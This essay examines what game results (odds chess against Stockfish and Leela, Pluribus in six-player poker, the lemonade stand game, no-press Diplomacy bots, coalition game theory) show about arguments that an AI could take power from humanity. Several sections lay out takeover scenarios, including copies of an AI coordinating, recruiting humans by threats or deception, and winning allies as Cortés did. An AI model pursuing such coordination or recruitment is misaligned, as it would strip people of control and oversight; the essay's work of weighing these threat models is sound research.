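# What multiplayer games can and cannot tell us about a contest between AI and humanity

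## The claims that game results are used to support

A takeover argument is an argument that a sufficiently capable AI, or a group of AIs, could seize decisive power from humanity against its will. Nobody can test this by experiment, so people on both sides of the debate look to smaller contests with known outcomes, most often chess. Programs have beaten the best human players for decades, and chess ratings measure the size of the gap. But chess has only two sides, each controlled by a single decision-maker. A struggle between AI and humanity would involve many governments, companies and publics, and probably many AI systems, any of which could form or abandon alliances. Games for three or more players resemble this more closely, and researchers have built AI for several of them. The value of each game result as evidence depends on transfer, the degree to which the result also holds in the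 real situation that someone uses it to predict.

### Chess with pieces missing

Robert Miles, who makes educational videos about AI safety, compared humanity fighting an AGI (artificial general intelligence, a machine with the full range of human intellectual abilities) to an amateur playing a chess grandmaster. He thought it pointless to go into the details of the fight, because "you just cannot expect to win against a superior opponent". The introductory site AISafety.info makes the argument more carefully: you can predict that Magnus Carlsen will find better moves than you do, even though you cannot predict which ones he will use to beat you. This inference works only where there are a great many possible strategies, so that a better searcher has something to find, and the site's writers think this is easily true of the real world. People still use chess stories this way in the debate.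 In *The Tale of the Top-Tier Intellect*, a parable from November 2025, a player reasons that a professional who has played three times as many games can be only slightly better.

In *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, the blogger titotal tested Miles's comparison by playing Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs, with some of its pieces removed, which chess players call giving odds. titotal's strength was about 1100 Elo, and Stockfish 14's was about 3549. On the Elo scale, a player rated *d* points below an opponent has an expected score of 1/(1 + 10^(*d*/400)), so titotal's expected score in an even game was roughly 1 in 1.3 million.

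titotal won nine games out of ten when the chess engine played without its queen, and wins and losses were about even when it played without two bishops. Removing a rook hardly helped, as titotal needed about twenty games to get a draw and thirty more to get a win, a win rate of around 2%.

The winning method at queen odds was to trade pieces. Under the usual point values (queen nine, rook five, bishop and knight three, pawn one), the human starts with 39 points to the engine's 30, a lead of 30%. After both sides trade off their bishops and knights, the human leads 27 to 18, or by 50%, and the engine has fewer pieces with which to set traps. titotal concluded from this that a large enough resource advantage will beat any amount of skill, and that humans might have such an advantage if they caught a rogue AI early, while it still relied on them for electricity and servers. titotal also conceded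 that the real world has secret information, new technology, defection and betrayal, all of which favour the cleverer side.

Later results have changed the numbers considerably, and two terms help explain why. Chess is a two-player zero-sum game, meaning that whatever one side gains, the other loses. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, in which no player can gain by changing only their own. The chess site Lichess explains the idea with rock-paper-scissors in *Why Leela Plays Bad Moves (That Work)*. If you choose each option at random a third of the time, nobody can beat you on average, but you also gain no advantage over someone who always throws rock. To exploit that habit, you must throw paper more often, which leaves you open to scissors.

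Like the random thrower, Stockfish plays cautiously, choosing moves that hold up against the best reply. This is a poor policy for a side that is already a queen down, because that side will lose to the best replies whatever it plays. The odds bots built on another engine, Leela Chess Zero, try to induce human mistakes instead. They avoid exchanges even when this worsens their position, and they steer into pawn structures that few people have studied. *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* says that their training used a model of how humans in general play.

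In November 2025 such a bot played 31 games without one of its rooks in Jerusalem, against opponents ranging from strong club players to an international master (the title below grandmaster). The humans had ninety minutes each plus thirty seconds a move. The bot won 18, drew 8 and lost 5, according to Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025), and every human win had a computer-rated accuracy of at least 97%. According to the same account, a human needs to be close to international master strength to break even in games of a few minutes when the bot plays without its queen. In a later public challenge, the bot played without its queen and the human without a knight. Several grandmasters tried, but Jeffery Xiong was the only player to outscore the bot, winning the prize by 20 points to 14, as Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) reports.

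So an amateur rated 1100 could beat an engine that was a queen down largely because nobody had designed that engine to play with that handicap. Some of the difference comes from the time limit, though. The Leela Chess Zero project estimates that at rook odds, moving from very fast to slow games is worth about 600 Elo points to strong humans. And the human still wins at some handicap, which is all titotal needed to answer Miles.

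### A lone conqueror and an army of copies

Erik Hoel, a neuroscientist by training, takes the argument from resources much further in the Intrinsic Perspective essay *Superintelligence faces a no-win scenario*. Hoel imagines a machine with a hundredfold advantage over humans at every kind of problem, gives it only a king and pawns, and expects to beat it with ordinary chess. In StarCraft, a computer game where players gather resources and build armies in real time, Hoel thinks great human players would probably win consistently with a thirty-second head start.

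Hoel then imagines a game called Conquer the World, in which a lone agent must conquer every nation on earth without dying, using whatever resources it starts with. He compares this to a StarCraft match in which the machine has a single drone and humanity has bases across the entire map, and concludes that no strategy wins consistently. A reader commented that a clever machine would not need to play this game, since people might simply give it control.

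Hoel's conclusion depends on the assumptions that the agent is alone and that one player controls all the bases on the map. Hoel later gave up the first assumption. In the Intrinsic Perspective essay *I am Bing, and I am evil*, written in February 2023 after Microsoft released an erratic chatbot, Hoel wrote that "every individual AI is an army waiting to happen," because an escaped AI could begin by copying itself a million times.

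Holden Karnofsky's argument in the Cold Takes essay *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* rests on that possibility. The argument does not require the AIs to be cleverer than people. If training the first human-level system takes 10^30 computer operations and running one copy takes 10^14 operations a second, the computing power used for training could then run copies for a total of 10^16 seconds, enough for several hundred million copies to work for a year. Karnofsky compares this with the world's working-age population of about five billion, and expects the number of copies to grow as they earn money and rent more hardware. Karnofsky argues that AIs in such numbers could defeat "the combined forces of the entire world".

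Karnofsky also argues that a balance of power among the many companies and governments with AI would not help if the AIs on every side were willing to coordinate with each other. Warning signs might not help either, since civil wars and revolutions have them too, and people still go from peace to fighting quickly once they see a chance of success. The AIs could also recruit humans with threats, deception or honest promises of good treatment later.

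All of this depends on the premise that the AIs coordinate to overthrow humanity, which Karnofsky openly assumes for the sake of argument. In a footnote on how they might coordinate, he suggests little more than opening email accounts and writing to each other.

The two essays differ mainly in who they assume will form a coalition, humans for Hoel and AIs for Karnofsky, more than in their views of intelligence. A coalition is a group of players who coordinate their moves for joint gain. A three-player game shows how much this can matter. Each player secretly writes down the name of one of the others. If two name each other, the third pays each of them fifty cents; otherwise no money changes hands. If all three choose names at random, they are in a Nash equilibrium and each breaks even on average. But if two agree beforehand to name each other, the third loses a dollar every round, whatever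 name they write. Equilibrium play, which nobody can beat on average in rock-paper-scissors, gives no protection here against two opponents acting together.

### Four claims in one argument

Takeover arguments usually run several claims together, and each claim needs a different kind of game as evidence.

- Claim A: a more capable agent outplays opponents who act separately.
- Claim B: it beats a united humanity despite having fewer resources.
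- Claim C: humans will not unite against it in time.
- Claim D: it can win human or AI allies.

Evidence for claim A has to come from a game with at least three players, each playing for themselves. Poker with several players is the natural candidate because its rules forbid collusion, so two friends at the table may not form a coalition by signaling their cards to each other. Claim A does not require superiority at everything. *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn't need to be)* points out that the engine misjudges certain drawn positions and still easily beats every human it plays.

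Chess at odds falls under claim B. It sets a more skilled player against one with more material, and a single mind directs each side. Hoel's StarCraft match has the same form, as does AISafety.info's argument that humans would defeat chimpanzees that banded together against us, even at equal numbers. Miles's grandmaster also fits here, but plays without a handicap, so the comparison leaves out the half of claim B that people dispute.

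Chess provides no evidence about claim C, because one player moves all the pieces on a side and cooperation among them cannot fail. A relevant game would let players stop a leader by acting together, but would also give each of them a reason to leave the effort to others or make a private deal with the leader. Judging whether states behave that way in practice requires evidence from history as well as from games.

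A game can support claim D only if its players can talk, make promises and change sides. Daniel Kokotajlo made the strongest historical case for this claim in the talk *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*. Kokotajlo was responding to a simple model of conquest, in which an AI that starts in a laboratory with little money must become stronger than the rest of the world combined. Hernán Cortés never had that kind of strength. According to Kokotajlo, native allies made up 98% of Cortés's army, and each victory brought in more of them. Kokotajlo calls military takeover "a diplomatic process" of convincing people to obey you.

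In the discussion after the talk, a commenter added that the local peoples were hostile to one another and looked for partners against the strongest power nearby. The weaker peoples did unite against the strongest player, as someone who doubts claim C would hope, but they thought that was the Aztecs, not the Spanish. The successful conquests may also be unrepresentative. Asked about conquistadors who failed, Kokotajlo guessed that six to a dozen parties had wandered the Americas and died of starvation or something similar.

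How the claims combine is easier to see with some notation. Let *u* be the probability that humans unite in time, *a* the AI's chance of winning if they do not, and *b* its chance if they do. An attempt at takeover then succeeds with probability

(1 − *u*) × *a* + *u* × *b*.

With invented values of 0.9 for *a* and 0.1 for *b*, the AI wins half the time if humans are as likely to unite as not, and 18% of the time if they are 90% likely to unite. The outcome then depends mostly on Claim C, and a chess match doesn't reduce that uncertainty because it is evidence about *b* at most. If *b* is also high, as Karnofsky believes, *u* matters little. Claim D affects all three quantities, because allies strengthen the AI and every human who joins it is lost to the coalition against it.

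In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman deny that an AI would seize power through "3-dimensional chess". Someone could agree with them and still believe, on the basis of claims C and D, that an AI that is not a great strategist could take over if its opponents were divided and it had something to offer some of them.

### When a game result is evidence

A game result supports a claim only if the result is more likely when the claim is true than when it is false. Suppose you give a claim even odds, then see a result that had an 80% chance if the claim is true and a 40% chance if it is false. The result was twice as likely if the claim is true, so your odds double to two to one, a probability of about 67%. If the result had an 80% chance either way, your odds should not change, however impressive it is.

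Many familiar chess results fail this test as evidence on claim B. Stockfish beats every human in an even game, but Hoel expected that as much as Karnofsky did. titotal's nine wins out of ten are hardly better evidence, because someone who believes that AI would defeat a united humanity can also believe that a player with an extra queen would beat Stockfish. Those wins do refute the statement that nobody can expect to beat a superior opponent, because one counterexample is enough to refute a universal statement.

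The Jerusalem games are more informative because they surprised people. According to Leela Chess Zero, chess players had thought it obvious for decades that a master with an extra rook would win a slow game. Anyone who believed that material advantages generally outweigh skill had reason to be less confident of that after the games. *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* recommends playing the bot for this reason, but warns that the collected results probably overstate the bot's strength somewhat.

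The other requirement is that the result must not depend on a rule the real world lacks. You can check this by imagining the game without the rule and asking whether the same side would still win. titotal's trading strategy works because captured pieces stay off the board and no piece changes colour. If the engine could rebuild its army, as Karnofsky's copies do, or buy one of the human's rooks, trading down would no longer be safe. Other rules of chess help the engine, since its opponent cannot cut its power and has to move even when short of time.

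Before dismissing a game result because of a rule, we should ask which side the rule favours. Leela's bots win from a rook down without hiding anything or recruiting anyone, so in that respect their record understates what skill could do where both are allowed. The short clock in the queen-for-knight challenge makes the bot's record look better than it would at a slower pace, and the Leela Chess Zero project expects the results to worsen with every minute added.

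How an AI learned to play can also limit what a game result shows. Many game programs learn through self-play, in which an AI improves by playing against copies of itself. In rock-paper-scissors, a program that plays rock too often starts losing to a copy that has shifted towards paper, then paper starts losing to scissors, and over many rounds the average for each move settles near a third. In a two-player zero-sum game, a strategy of that kind is also safe against opponents it has never played. That guarantee no longer holds with a third player, because the other two may behave in ways the copies never did, or may act together. Pluribus, which learned poker mainly through self-play, still beat professionals in six-player games where the rules forbade collusion.

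## Self-play in poker and in Diplomacy without talk

To explain Pluribus's success, it helps to see first where the two-player guarantee comes from. Suppose that in a two-player zero-sum game you win *v* on average when both sides play their equilibrium strategies. If you keep to yours, your opponent cannot gain by switching to another. Because the game is zero-sum, this means you win at least *v* on average against anyone. In a fair game, or one where the players take turns in the better seat, *v* is zero, so you cannot lose on average.

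In an equilibrium with three players, a rival who switches strategy alone still can't gain. But the switch may move money from you to the other player without the rival losing anything.

### Three lemonade stands

*The Lemonade Stand Game Competition* (Zinkevich, Bowling and Wunder, 2011) describes a small game in which this happens. Each night for 100 nights, three sellers simultaneously pick one of twelve spots around a circular beach, numbered like a clock, and customers walk to the nearest stand. If the three spots differ, each seller earns in dollars the sum of the distances to the next stand clockwise and anticlockwise. For example, stands at 3, 6 and 10 o'clock earn $8, $7 and $9. If two sellers pick the same spot, they earn $6 each and the third earns $12. If all three pick the same spot, they earn $8 each. The total is always $24.

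A seller's distances to the other two stands add up to the gap between those stands. A seller who moves within that gap therefore earns the same amount, but shifts money from one neighbour to the other.

Evenly spaced stands, say at 12, 4 and 8, are a Nash equilibrium in which everyone earns $8. So are stands at 1, 5 and 9, and there are two more such sets. Suppose each seller works out an equilibrium alone and they end up at 12, 1 and 2, which belong to three different sets. The seller at 1 earns $2 and the others earn $11 each, although all three followed an equilibrium strategy. This cannot happen in a two-player zero-sum game, because combining the players' strategies from different equilibria always produces another equilibrium with the same payoffs.

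Two sellers can also settle on opposite sides of the island. The third then earns $6 from any spot, and the pair shares $18. Six dollars is the game's guaranteed value, the amount a player can secure even if everyone else unites against them. A seller can average at least that much by picking a spot at random every night.

Nine teams entered programs in each of the first two tournaments, in 2009 and 2010. The programs could not talk, yet two of the three players stood opposite each other in 67.6% of rounds in the first year and 96.7% in the second. Random play would produce such a pair in about 23% of rounds. In a trial before the first tournament, a program that never moved had beaten various sophisticated AI programs, presumably because the spot opposite it was easy to find.

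*Automated Planning in Repeated Adversarial Games* (Munoz de Cote, Chapman and colleagues, 2012) describes a player called TeamUP that was built around this idea. TeamUP scores each opponent on how close it comes to standing still, and on how close it comes to making the best reply to another player's last move. TeamUP can easily follow an opponent that stands still, or lead one that replies to its moves. Against programs from the first tournament, it scored higher than the program that had won. So a ban on talking does not prevent alliances in a game where players meet repeatedly and can see each other's moves.

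MacQueen and Wright (2023), in *Guarantees for Self-Play in Multiplayer Games via Polymatrix Decomposability*, give an example that looks more like politics. Player 0 can relax or defend, with no penalty for defending. Players 1 and 2 can each attack player 0 or attack each other. If they attack each other, their attacks cancel out, player 0 can safely relax, and everyone scores zero. This is an equilibrium, because if player 1 alone switches to attacking player 0, it gains one point from player 0 but loses one to player 2, whose attack is no longer cancelled. But if both attack player 0, they gain one point each and player 0 loses two. Self-play can teach a program to relax as player 0, because the copies playing the other two seats always attacked each other during training.

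### How Pluribus plays

Brown and Sandholm (2019), who built Pluribus, knew their methods came with no guarantee for six players. They also doubted that an equilibrium was the right goal, given examples like the lemonade stands. They aimed instead for a program that consistently beats human professionals in practice.

Their game was no-limit Texas hold'em. Each player holds two private cards, and up to five shared cards appear face up over four betting rounds. In each round, players can fold (give up the hand), call (match the current bet) or raise by up to all their chips. Pluribus simplifies this enormous game before learning it. It considers one to fourteen bet sizes at any point, and it may treat similar hands, such as a nine-high straight and a ten-high straight, as identical.

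Six copies of the program then played each other, starting with random moves and using no human games. The learning method is called counterfactual regret minimization. In every round of training, the program picks one seat, deals a hand and plays it out. It then goes back over each decision made in that seat and works out what the other options would have earned. This calculation can be exact because the other seats are played by copies of the program, whose responses it can compute.

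For each option, the program keeps a running total, called regret, of how much more or less that option would have earned than the current strategy did. Options with higher regret become more likely next time. A common rule is to choose options in proportion to their positive regrets, so if folding has a regret of −20, calling 30 and raising 10, the program calls three times in four, raises once in four and never folds. Early in training, Pluribus gives later rounds more weight because the first rounds were random and therefore bad. After 100 rounds, the first round counts for about 0.02% of the total instead of 1%.

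Brown and Sandholm call the result the blueprint, a rough strategy for the entire game. Computing it took eight days on one 64-core server and cost about $144 in rented computing time.

During a real hand, Pluribus mostly follows the blueprint in the first betting round. After that, it searches for a strategy better suited to the situation. Looking ahead is harder in poker than in chess because the cards are hidden. The same problem arises in rock-paper-scissors if one player chooses first and keeps the choice secret. If that player is a program that looks one move ahead and assumes the opponent will pick each option a third of the time, it finds that rock, paper and scissors are all worth zero. It then has no reason not to play rock every time, but a real opponent would respond by switching to paper.

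Pluribus avoids this mistake by allowing for opponents who change their approach. Where the search stops looking ahead, each player can choose among four ways of playing the rest of the hand: the blueprint, or versions of it that lean towards folding, calling or raising. A plan that works against only one of these scores poorly in the search. Pluribus also calculates what it would do with every hand it could be holding before playing the one it has. If it bet only with the best cards, opponents would learn to fold whenever it bet.

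The search takes between one and 33 seconds on two ordinary processors. Pluribus never adjusts to the habits of particular opponents.

### The matches against professionals

Brown and Sandholm first had Pluribus play against five humans at a time, drawn from thirteen professionals who had each won more than a million dollars at poker. Over 12 days and 10,000 hands, Pluribus won an average of 0.048 big blinds per hand, with a standard error of 0.025. (The big blind is a bet that one player must make before seeing any cards.) A program with no real edge would do at least this well 2.8% of the time.

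These figures are corrected for luck by subtracting an estimate of how much the cards themselves were worth. According to Facebook AI (2019), whose researchers worked on Pluribus with Carnegie Mellon University, the correction cut the number of hands needed roughly tenfold. Professionals consider a win rate of this size very high. The true rate is uncertain, though, because the range within two standard errors of the estimate runs from about zero to almost 100.

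In the other experiment, one professional sat with five copies of Pluribus. Darren Elias and Chris Ferguson played 5,000 hands each and lost an average of 32 thousandths of a big blind per hand, with a standard error of 15 and a *p*-value of 0.014. Elias lost 40 and Ferguson 25, and Ferguson's losses alone could easily have been bad luck. Facebook AI later added Linus Loeliger, whom many consider the best player at this form of poker. Loeliger lost 5, with a standard error of 10, which is indistinguishable from breaking even.

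In the games with one human and five copies, each copy played to win chips for itself, from the other copies as much as from the human. The copies were not on the same side, so the setup only looks like a small version of the army of copies that Karnofsky worries about.

MacQueen and Wright suggest that self-play worked in poker, though it can fail badly with lemonade stands, because poker between good players is close to a bundle of separate duels. In an exact bundle, your winnings are the sum of what you win from each opponent, and your opponents cannot hurt you more by coordinating than by each acting alone. Their attack-and-defend game is an exact bundle, but relaxing is a poor strategy in each duel on its own. Self-play is safe in such games when the strategies it produces are also close to equilibrium in every duel.

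They turn this into a bound. Let *δ* measure how far the game's payoffs are from those of a bundle of duels, and let *γ* be the most that a player could gain by switching strategy in any one duel. With *n* players, a strategy learned through self-play then does worse against new opponents than it did in training by at most

(*n* − 1) × *γ* + 2 × *δ*.

Six-player hold'em is too large for this calculation, so MacQueen and Wright tried it on a three-player poker game with eight cards and two betting rounds. Among strategies learned through self-play, *δ* averaged 0.009 and *γ* 0.004, which gives a bound of 0.026. When they played strategies from separate training runs against each other, the worst shortfall averaged about 40% of the bound. Both *δ* and *γ* were much higher in a toy version of Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which self-play is known to produce incompatible habits.

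This is a plausible explanation for Pluribus's success, but the small game is very different from hold'em. The calculation also assumes that opponents choose their strategies independently, so it doesn't cover two players who signal their cards to each other.

### What kept alliances out of the poker games

Poker's rules treat players as individuals. The World Series of Poker's code of conduct (2008) forbids "collusion in any form". *Etiquette* (Devereux, 2025) quotes a tournament rule that begins "Poker is an individual game" and punishes collusion with disqualification. Card Player's *Why Does the World Series of Poker Have Such Detailed Rules* interprets the World Series rule as aimed mainly at players who conspire to disadvantage a third player.

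Players sometimes have reasons to break these rules. In 2025, the last two players in a World Series event were competing for more than $1.25 million when a side payment caused a collusion controversy. An online poker room had promised certain players an extra $1 million if they won while wearing its patch. Two finalists can then have more money between them if a player with such a deal wins, so the contest is no longer zero-sum. According to Card Player's *2026 World Series Of Poker Rule Change* (2026), the organisers have since banned players from accepting such payouts.

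In the main text of their article, Brown and Sandholm mention no explicit ban on collusion among the humans in their experiments, but the setup made collusion difficult and unrewarding. Each professional played under an alias and did not know who else was taking part. The aliases stayed the same throughout, so players could study each other's habits, but they could not contact a friend to agree on signals. They also had no way to negotiate or make promises within the game.

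The pay discouraged alliances too. The professionals divided $50,000 according to their results. Pay could range from $0.40 to $1.60 for each hand a professional played, and averaged $1. Because the total was fixed, the humans as a group could not earn more by beating Pluribus. Any bonus for one professional came out of the others' pay, so a pact against Pluribus would have been worth joining only for those who expected a larger share.

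Pluribus plays a fixed strategy and does not know who its opponents are, so it could not form alliances, and five copies at one table could not recognise each other. Brown and Sandholm point this out to show that the test was fair to the human, and it was. For the same reason, the experiment cannot show what copies would do if they could find each other and agree to cooperate.

### Diplomacy and its version without talk

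Diplomacy is a board game for seven players that makes cooperation almost unavoidable. Each player controls a great power on a map of Europe with 75 provinces, 34 of which contain supply centres. A power starts with three or four centres and one unit, either an army or a fleet, for each. It gains units as it captures centres, and it wins outright by holding 18.

All players write down their orders in secret and reveal them together. A unit can stay where it is, move to a neighbouring province, carry an army across water or support another unit. All units are equally strong, so a lone attacker cannot dislodge a defender, but an attacker with one supporter can dislodge a defender that has none. A unit can support any player's unit, but the support has no effect unless it matches the order that unit was actually given.

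Two neighbours can therefore overrun a third whom neither could defeat alone, if they agree on who attacks, who supports and where. Either can betray the other on any turn. *No Press Diplomacy* (Paquette, Lu and colleagues, 2019) describes the game as a mix of teamwork and betrayal.

Most games between experienced players end in a draw, or close to it, because the other players join forces to stop anyone approaching 18 centres. Researchers usually score a draw by dividing the square of each player's number of centres by the sum of all the squares. Three survivors with 17, 10 and 7 centres would score 66%, 23% and 11%. The seven players' scores add up to 100%, so a player of average strength in the group averages one seventh, or 14.3%.

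In ordinary Diplomacy, players spend most of their time negotiating. The version without talk, which players call no-press, leaves only the moves. You can still propose an alliance by supporting a neighbour's unit, and your neighbour can accept by doing the same for you. No-press Diplomacy is a useful contrast with poker because players act alone in both games, but in Diplomacy they do badly unless they find someone to work with.

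### Self-play learns its own customs

Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, trained a program called DORA entirely through self-play. A player often has more than 10^20 possible combinations of orders on a turn, so DORA compares a limited set of promising ones. It estimates an equilibrium among them and looks for better combinations by changing the orders of a few neighbouring units at a time.

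DORA's first test was a popular two-player variant, France against Austria, played on the same map. Top players of the variant could practise against DORA as much as they liked before the official games. DORA won all 13 games as Austria and most of the 13 as France, the harder side. Its average score was 78% after a correction for luck.

Even there, DORA had only approximated an equilibrium. Bakhtin and colleagues trained another program solely to beat DORA, and it won about 90% of its games against DORA. A program can be better than every human and still have weaknesses that an opponent trained to beat it will find.

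The results were very different in the seven-player game. The main comparisons put one program among six copies of another. SearchBot, an earlier program, combined learning from human games with some search. Bakhtin and colleagues also trained a version of their program that started from human play instead of random moves.

| One player | Six opponents | Average score of the one (par 14.3%) |
|---|---|---|
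| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% |
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
| DORA | DORA from another training run | 7.5% |
| DORA from another training run | DORA | 3.2% |
| Version that started from human play | SearchBot | 36.3% |
| Version that started from human play | DORA | 3.2% |
| DORA | Version that started from human play | 2.2% |

DORA did slightly worse than average among programs that play like humans, and those programs were nearly wiped out when they played among copies of DORA. If one of the two were simply stronger, it should have done well in both arrangements. Bakhtin and colleagues conclude that DORA had settled into a different equilibrium from the one humans play. For example, if everyone expects the western neighbour to attack and the eastern one to support, a newcomer who expects the reverse will keep giving useless support and receive none.

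The results from the two training runs support this explanation. Both programs used the same method and differed only in their random starting point, so neither had an advantage in skill, yet each did badly among copies of the other. The lemonade sellers had the same difficulty when each chose a sensible spot from a different equilibrium.

These results also give humans some reason to worry. Each copy of DORA played to maximize its own score, not to help the other copies. Their shared habits were still enough to hold a lone SearchBot to a score of 1.1%, when an average player would have scored 14.3%.

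### Staying close to human play

The remedy came a year later. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, trained a program called Diplodocus through self-play, but with a penalty for moving away from human habits. A separate network had learned from records of human games how likely people are to choose each move. During self-play, every simulated player tries to maximise

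expected score − *λ* × distance from human play,

where the distance is a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ (the Kullback–Leibler divergence). The number *λ* sets the strength of the penalty.

After enough rounds of calculation, the program's chance of choosing a move becomes proportional to how often humans choose it, multiplied by e^(*Q*/*λ*), where *Q* is the move's expected score. Suppose people choose a familiar move with an expected score of 0.30 80% of the time, and an unusual move with an expected score of 0.35 the other 20%. With *λ* at 10, the program copies people almost exactly. At 0.1 it picks the unusual move 29% of the time, and at 0.01, 97% of the time. So the program departs from human habits when another move has a clearly higher expected score, and otherwise keeps to what the other players are likely to expect.

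Diplodocus also varies *λ* from player to player in its calculations to reflect differences between people. Some simulated opponents stick to human habits, while others focus more on getting the best score. In real games, Diplodocus itself plays with a very low *λ*, choosing strong replies to the fairly conventional play it predicts from others.

Bakhtin and colleagues then organised a tournament of 200 games with 62 people, from beginners to experts. Each game had six humans and one of four programs, and each program played 50 games. Two versions of Diplodocus averaged 27% and 26%, each with a standard error of 4 points. DORA averaged 13%. A fourth program, trained only to exploit a model of ordinary human play, averaged 23%.

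Among the 43 participants who played at least five games, the two versions of Diplodocus ranked first and third on an Elo scale adjusted for multiplayer games. DORA ranked 32nd. The best-placed human averaged 25% over 13 games, and Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge that the results don't conclusively show that Diplodocus is better than the best people. The results also don't clearly distinguish Diplodocus from the program that only exploits ordinary play. That program outscored DORA by ten points, about twice the standard error of the difference, which suggests that knowing how people play accounts for much of the improvement.

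Three expert players studied some of the games without knowing which program had played them. One thought DORA "seemed to invite its own demise" by picking fights it should have avoided. Another noticed that the program did not allow for vindictiveness and repeatedly played as if a neighbour would not attack when attacking was a bad move. All three named a version of Diplodocus as the strongest program and the one they would most like to cooperate with. They otherwise disagreed a good deal, and the version that two of them considered the best was very weak according to the third.

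A more recent program, DipLLM (Xu, Chai and colleagues, 2025), reached a high level with about 1.5% as much game data as Cicero, a well-known program that also negotiates in words. DipLLM is a general language model trained further on Diplomacy positions, and it chooses orders for one unit at a time. Against a mixed group of programs in the no-press game, DipLLM averaged 23.0% and Cicero 20.8%, both without search. DORA averaged 5.7% in the same group.

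Xu and colleagues tested DipLLM only against other programs. They trained it on examples from a program that imitates human players, so it stayed close to human play by design. Language models in general learn from what people have written, which includes a great deal about how people behave. DORA's difficulties are therefore a poor guide to what such models would do among humans.

### What poker supports

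The poker matches are good evidence for claim A, that a more capable agent outplays opponents who act separately. Theory did not guarantee this result, so the program could easily have lost. Hold'em has hidden information and bluffing, which chess lacks, but the professionals still lost to a cheap program that never adapted to them.

Pluribus's edge in any single hand was small, however. The standard error implies that the typical swing in one hand was about 2.5 big blinds, even after the correction for luck, and Pluribus's average gain was about a fiftieth of that. Its skill stood out from chance only after thousands of hands, while an attempt at takeover might happen only a few times, or once. In that respect the matches are more like years of competition in business or finance than a single decisive gamble.

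No-press Diplomacy adds a condition to claim A. When an agent needs help from others to do well, it has to know how those particular others cooperate. DORA lacked this knowledge despite its skill at the two-player game. Other agents gained it by training on human play, so an AI can meet this condition.

The poker results are not evidence for or against claim B, about beating a united humanity. Pluribus's record gives no reason to expect that it would still have come out ahead if the five professionals had been allowed to see each other's cards and divide their winnings afterwards. It was not trained against such opponents.

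Claim C is about whether humans would unite in time, but the poker professionals had nothing to gain as a group from uniting, because the prize pool was fixed. The Diplomacy tournament came closer to raising the question, because players there can combine against anyone. But Bakhtin and colleagues paid people by the hour to discourage collusion, and kept all players anonymous partly because they feared that the humans would gang up on the program. The participants knew that every game included an AI, but not which player it was.

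Poker has no bearing on claim D, since Pluribus had no way to recruit anyone. Diplodocus could try to recruit other players by supporting their units, and they could support its units in return. The experts thought it used support as a signal effectively at least some of the time. This is modest evidence that an AI can win human allies without talking, though those allies may have thought it was human.

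## What a coalition can take from a stronger player

Pluribus never faced opponents who had agreed to work together, so its record doesn't show how much it could have lost to such a group. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who founded game theory in the 1940s, found a way to measure what a group can secure by cooperating. For every group of players *S*, they defined *v*(*S*) as the total payoff the group can guarantee itself, and they called *v* the characteristic function of the game.

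To find *v*(*S*), you treat the members of *S* as one player and everyone else as another. If the game divides a fixed total, the two sides have directly opposed interests, and the theory of two-player zero-sum games gives the amount each can guarantee itself. These amounts add up to the total, so an alliance of all your opponents can hold you down to the amount you can guarantee yourself but can't push you below it.

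### When an alliance is worth something

Suppose you hold 60 of the 100 tickets in a raffle and two rivals hold 20 each. You expect 60% of the prize. If your rivals pool their tickets, they expect 40%, the same total as before. In games like this, which von Neumann and Morgenstern called inessential, the values that players can guarantee themselves individually add up to the whole prize, so nobody gains by forming a coalition. Every two-player zero-sum game is also inessential, so even a lopsided chess match can't show us what allies are worth.

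Now suppose that any two of three players can claim the prize by agreeing on how to split it, while a player alone can secure nothing. This game is essential, meaning that the amounts the players can each secure alone add up to less than the total. The game in which three players secretly write down each other's names has the same structure. If everyone starts with a dollar, two players who name each other end up with all three dollars. The lemonade sellers' game is also essential, but less extreme, because each seller can secure $6 alone and alliances affect only the remaining $6 of the $24.

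### An AI and two rivals

Consider an AI and two rivals, B and C, who contest a prize worth 1. The numbers are invented. If nobody allies, the AI expects 0.6 and each rival expects 0.2. If B and C unite, they can hold the AI to 0.3. If the AI allies with either rival, the two of them take 0.95 and leave the other with 0.05. The characteristic function is therefore

*v*(AI) = 0.3, *v*(B) = *v*(C) = 0.05,

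*v*(AI, B) = *v*(AI, C) = 0.95, *v*(B, C) = 0.7,

*v*(AI, B, C) = 1.

The AI's 0.6 does not appear in these figures. It is the AI's share when nobody has made a deal, but every pair has a reason to make one. B and C can raise their joint share from 0.4 to 0.7, and the AI and B can raise theirs from 0.8 to 0.95.

A division of the prize is stable if no group could secure more for itself by breaking away. Game theorists call the set of stable divisions the core. For a division to be stable in this example, B and C must receive at least 0.7 between them, so the AI can have at most 0.3. The AI and C must receive at least 0.95 between them, so B can have at most 0.05, and the same reasoning limits C to 0.05. These limits add up to 0.4, which is less than the whole prize, so the core is empty. The same argument works for every essential game with a fixed total.

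In practice this means that somebody always has a better offer to make:

| Situation | AI | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody allies | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| B and C unite | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| The AI wins over B | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| C wins B back | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| The AI wins over C | 0.65 | 0.05 | 0.30 |

Both members of each new alliance get a larger share than they had in the previous row. After the last row, B can offer C 0.40 and keep 0.30, and the bargaining goes on. Even though nobody's ability changes, the AI's share can be anything from 0.3, if its rivals stay united, to 0.9, if it finds an ally who accepts the minimum.

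The mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to reduce all this to one figure per player. The players join a group one at a time in random order, and each receives the amount by which their arrival raises the group's guaranteed value. If the AI comes first, it adds 0.3. If it comes second, it raises a rival's 0.05 to 0.95, adding 0.9. If it comes last, it raises 0.7 to 1, adding 0.3. The average, its Shapley value, is 0.5. A rival adds 0.05, 0.65 or 0.05 in the same three positions, for an average of 0.25. On this measure, the possibility of alliances lowers the AI's share by a tenth of the prize, but the figure averages over many possible alliances and is a poor forecast of any single contest.

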